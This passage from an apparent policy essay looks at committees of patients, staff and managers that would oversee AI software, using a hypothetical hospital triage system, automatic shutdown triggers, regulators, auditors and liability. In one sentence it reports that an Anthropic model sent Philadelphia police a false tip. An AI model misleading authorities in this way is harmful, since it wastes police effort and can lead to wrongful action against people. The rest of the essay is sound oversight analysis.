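The European Economic and Social Committee (EESC), which advises the EU's institutions, includes employers, unions and civil society groups. In March 2026 it issued an opinion setting out what it describes as a roadmap for AI that strengthens workers' rights and improves the quality of jobs (EESC, 2026). The opinion is not binding, so it gives a hospital committee no right to documents and no power to stop a system unless the EU or a member state turns its ideas into law.

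*Strike while AI is hot*, from the think tank IPPR, makes a more direct proposal for Britain. It would legally require employers to disclose their use of AI to staff and to consult or even negotiate with them before introducing it.

### Shutdown powers in "The Last Vote"

*The Last Vote* (Sahoo and Chhawacharia, 2025) proposes much stronger powers. The public could comment on low-risk systems, and citizen panels would discuss medium-risk ones. For high-risk systems, affected communities and other groups would share the decision, with vetoes and a right of appeal.

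The plan would take six years to reach full coverage. Cities would first test oversight on systems such as political chatbots. In the third and fourth years, safety committees would gain the power to order design changes, restrict a system or shut it down, starting with AI used in politics, such as automated political advertising. In the fifth and sixth years, local boards of affected people and technical experts would begin reviewing systems with local effects, such as tools that produce teaching materials.

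Committees would act when a system's "Incident Severity Score" passed a threshold. The score combines the judgements of different groups, so each has an incentive to exaggerate. If seven groups each rated an incident 4 out of ten and the score were a simple average, one group could raise it from 4 to 4.9 by changing its rating to 10. In a close case, that could be enough to shut down a system. A company could also lower the score by giving an incident too low a rating. Sahoo and Chhawacharia acknowledge that their method may overlook strategic manipulation.

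They also concede that they have limited means of making powerful companies comply and no clear method of identifying legitimate community representatives. These gaps are serious because a committee that can order a shutdown needs someone to enforce the order and must be able to show whom its members represent. Starting with small city trials is sensible because they could show whether either problem can be solved.

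### A committee for the hospital

The table sets out one possible design for the ranking software. It combines parts that exist elsewhere, but nobody has tested the combination.

| Part | Rule |
|---|---|
| Members | Four patients, one nurse, one specialist and four managers, including one who can approve spending. Staff elect the nurse and the specialist. The developer answers questions but has no vote |
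| Documents before launch | The software's purpose, test results by patient group, known incidents, targets for staff, and results from a rehearsal of the paper list |
| Monthly review | Missed cases in each week, new incidents, overdue replies to recommendations, and a sample of patient files |
| Trigger | If the software ranks 16 or more urgent patients too low in one week, human review of every case starts the next working day |
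| Appeal | The hospital or developer has five working days to appeal, and the regulator has ten more to decide. Human review continues in the meantime |
| Enforcement | The health-care regulator can fine the hospital and order it to act. The purchase contract obliges the developer to supply documents and keep the previous version ready |

The software normally misses about eight of the hospital's 400 urgent patients a week. Even if nothing has changed, the count will reach 16 by chance about once every two or three years. Human review takes specialists 20 hours a week at three minutes a patient, so the hospital can manage an occasional false alarm.

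The trigger works without a vote, so nobody has to be brave enough to demand a stop, and managers cannot delay it by disagreeing. The committee still has to define a missed case in advance, and technical staff from outside the hospital should check the count. Otherwise managers could avoid the trigger by changing the definition.

Ten members working six hours a month would spend 720 hours a year on the committee, worth about $25,000 at the hourly value implied by Morse and colleagues' figures for factory committees. The hospital would also pay for its share of the technical staff. New America's *Working People Need Standing to Shape the AI Economy* argues that worker and community organisations need resources to take part where key decisions are made. The groups that nominate patient members would need such resources too.

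### The same faulty update, twice

Suppose the hospital's laboratory has changed the format of its blood-test results, and an update to the ranking software misreads the new format. Missed cases rise from eight to 20 a week. Doctors can identify each week's missed cases by the end of the following week, and human review brings the number back to eight. The figures are invented, but the delays are similar to those in real committees.

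| Time | Advisory powers only | Full set of powers |
|---|---|---|
| Before launch | The committee hears nothing | The committee sees test results, which look normal because the test used files in the old format |
| End of week 2 | A nurse has noticed ill patients near the bottom of the list | The count for week 1 is 20, and human review starts the next working day |
| End of week 4 | The nurse tells the monthly meeting, which asks for figures | The hospital returns to the previous version |
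| End of week 8 | The figures confirm the problem, and the committee recommends human review | The developer is testing a corrected update |
| End of week 11 | Managers refuse, saying that specialists have no time | The hospital is using the corrected update |
| End of week 16 | The developer's correction arrives | No further change |
| Extra missed cases | 16 × 12 = 192 | 2 × 12 = 24 |

If managers accepted the advisory committee's recommendation at the end of week 8, its total would fall to 96 missed cases. The stronger committee could do worse than the table shows. There is about a 15 per cent chance that the first week's count would be below 16 despite the fault, which would delay action by another week and add 12 missed cases. The developer might have prevented all the missed cases by testing the update on recent files.

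The automatic count contributed more than the committee in this case, so a regulator could arguably handle large, measurable faults by imposing the trigger alone. The committee is more useful for problems the trigger does not cover. The nurse could have told the developer that the laboratory had changed its format, and patient members could check whether specialists really were reading every file. If the fault had caused only four extra missed cases a week, the count would rarely have reached 16, and the nurse's observation might have been the first useful warning.

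### Speed, security and inconsistent decisions

Developers are right to worry that committees will slow down improvements. If a good update would reduce missed cases at this hospital from eight a week to six, a 30-day committee review would cause nearly nine avoidable missed cases. Catching the faulty update before launch would have prevented 24. On these figures, even if the committee catches every fault, a 30-day wait is worthwhile only if there is at least one such faulty update for about every three good ones.

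A fixed wait of 30 days therefore looks too long for many updates. A better rule would let an update go live as soon as an independent tester had run both it and the previous version on recent cases. Testing could take a few days if the hospital keeps a set of cases ready. Urgent security fixes should go live at once, and the tester can compare the versions afterwards.

Disclosure can also create security problems. If everyone learns which phrases move a patient up the list, some people will use them, and a description of an unrepaired weakness could help an attacker. Committee members rarely need these details, which an independent tester can examine in confidence. They do need to know how many patients the software misses and who those patients are likely to be.

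Inconsistent local decisions are harder to avoid. If ten hospitals return to the old version and ten keep the new one, the developer has to maintain both. In October 2026, a New Jersey state legislator's AI bills drew similar warnings about costs, fast-changing models and a patchwork of rules (Seewald, 2026, *Macurdy AI bills draw warnings about costs, rapidly advancing AI models*).

Some inconsistency between hospitals is reasonable, because a hospital that has practised working from a paper list can safely switch off software that another still needs. Local committees could decide how their own hospital uses the model and when specialists must review cases, while a regulator deals with faults that affect every customer. The committees shouldn't each redesign the model, and the developer would have to support only the current version and the one before it. A regional body could set one definition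 of a missed case, so developers wouldn't have to produce twenty different reports.

### Regulators, auditors and courts

Many lawmakers are trying to regulate AI directly. California's governor signed several union-sponsored bills on AI at work in September 2026, according to the California Federation of Labor Unions (2026). In November, New Jersey legislators were considering four bills on AI in employment, housing and insurance decisions (Brodner, *NJ lawmakers weigh new limits on AI use in business decisions*, 2026). The *New Jersey Responsible AI Advancement and Workforce Protection Act* (New Jersey Legislature, 2026) would add provisions on responsible AI use to the state's labour and anti-discrimination laws.

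New York's legislature has chosen a milder approach. Its AI Labor Information Act would require private employers to report how AI is affecting their workforce, and in August supporters were urging the governor to sign it, according to the New York State Senate's *Hinchey, Bronson, Labor Coalition Call for Signing of AI Labor Information Act* (2026). These reports could help a committee or regulator decide where to look, but they would not require employers to change anything.

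A capable regulator has clear advantages over a committee. It can impose the same rule on every hospital, demand documents from the developer, and order changes that managers dislike. It also does not need patients to volunteer their time. A government that can fund only one of the two should choose the regulator, because a committee without outside enforcement may change little. But inspectors visit rarely and depend on others to tell them where to look, so they would be unlikely to know that a laboratory had changed the format of its blood tests.

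Auditors can test software more thoroughly than most committees or inspectors. Their main weakness is that the software may change soon after the audit. Firms may also avoid the audit. New York City requires employers to publish bias audits of certain automated hiring tools. In 2024, Lucas Wright and colleagues checked 391 employers and found audits from only 18. They could not tell how many of the others were breaking the law, because employers largely decided for themselves whether it applied. A committee inside the company could at least ask how managers had reached that decision.

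Liability gives hospitals and developers a financial reason to prevent harm, and it can compensate victims, which a committee cannot do. But victims must first discover what happened and then prove the cause. With the faulty update, the software misses 20 patients a week, of whom it would have missed eight anyway. The chance that the update caused any one patient's delay is

12 ÷ 20 = 60%

Many courts ask whether something was more likely than not to have caused the harm, so these patients might win on the figures alone. If the update had raised missed cases only from eight to twelve a week, the chance that it caused any given one would be 4 ÷ 12, or 33 per cent. Every patient would then lose on the figures alone, even though the update had harmed four people a week. The hospital could identify those four by running all twelve files through the previous version, but only if it had kept that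 version and the files. A committee that required the hospital to keep them would make lawsuits fairer to both sides.

The combination is stronger than any one part because patients and staff can report what an auditor would miss, an auditor can check whether their suspicions are right, and a regulator can act on the findings. But each may leave the work to the others, as committees and inspectors did in Ontario before SARS. The law should therefore require inspectors to make some visits on their own initiative and bar hospitals from using the existence of a committee as a defence in court.

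### Where a committee is a poor tool

A committee is of little use when people cannot tell that they have been affected. If a lender's software never shows its best offer to people in certain districts, they will not complain about an offer they have not seen. A regulator can check for this by demanding the lender's data or submitting matched applications that differ only in the address. A committee of borrowers would have nothing to add until someone had done this.

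Some systems affect people who have no connection with the operator. The Philadelphia police had no dealings with Anthropic before one of its models sent them a false tip, so nobody could have given them a committee seat in advance. Political persuasion by AI raises the opposite problem, because it can affect every voter. A committee of a dozen people cannot represent the electorate better than an elected legislature can, which is a reason to doubt the decision in "The Last Vote" to apply its shutdown powers to political AI first.

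Joint committees are also poorly suited to preventing very rare disasters. They learn from near misses and small failures, and a system may have none before its first serious failure. Frequent meetings about minor errors could even make everyone too confident.

The clearest case for using something other than a joint committee is a danger that exists before deployment. For example, a developer may find during testing that a new model can help people break into computer networks, or a thief may copy the model before its release. No users or patients have experience with the model yet, and showing the test results to more people may increase the risk. Specialist evaluators with secure access and a regulator that can delay the release are much better suited to this job. A hospital committee could become useful later, when the hospital wants to buy a product built on the model and patients and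 staff have something to observe.
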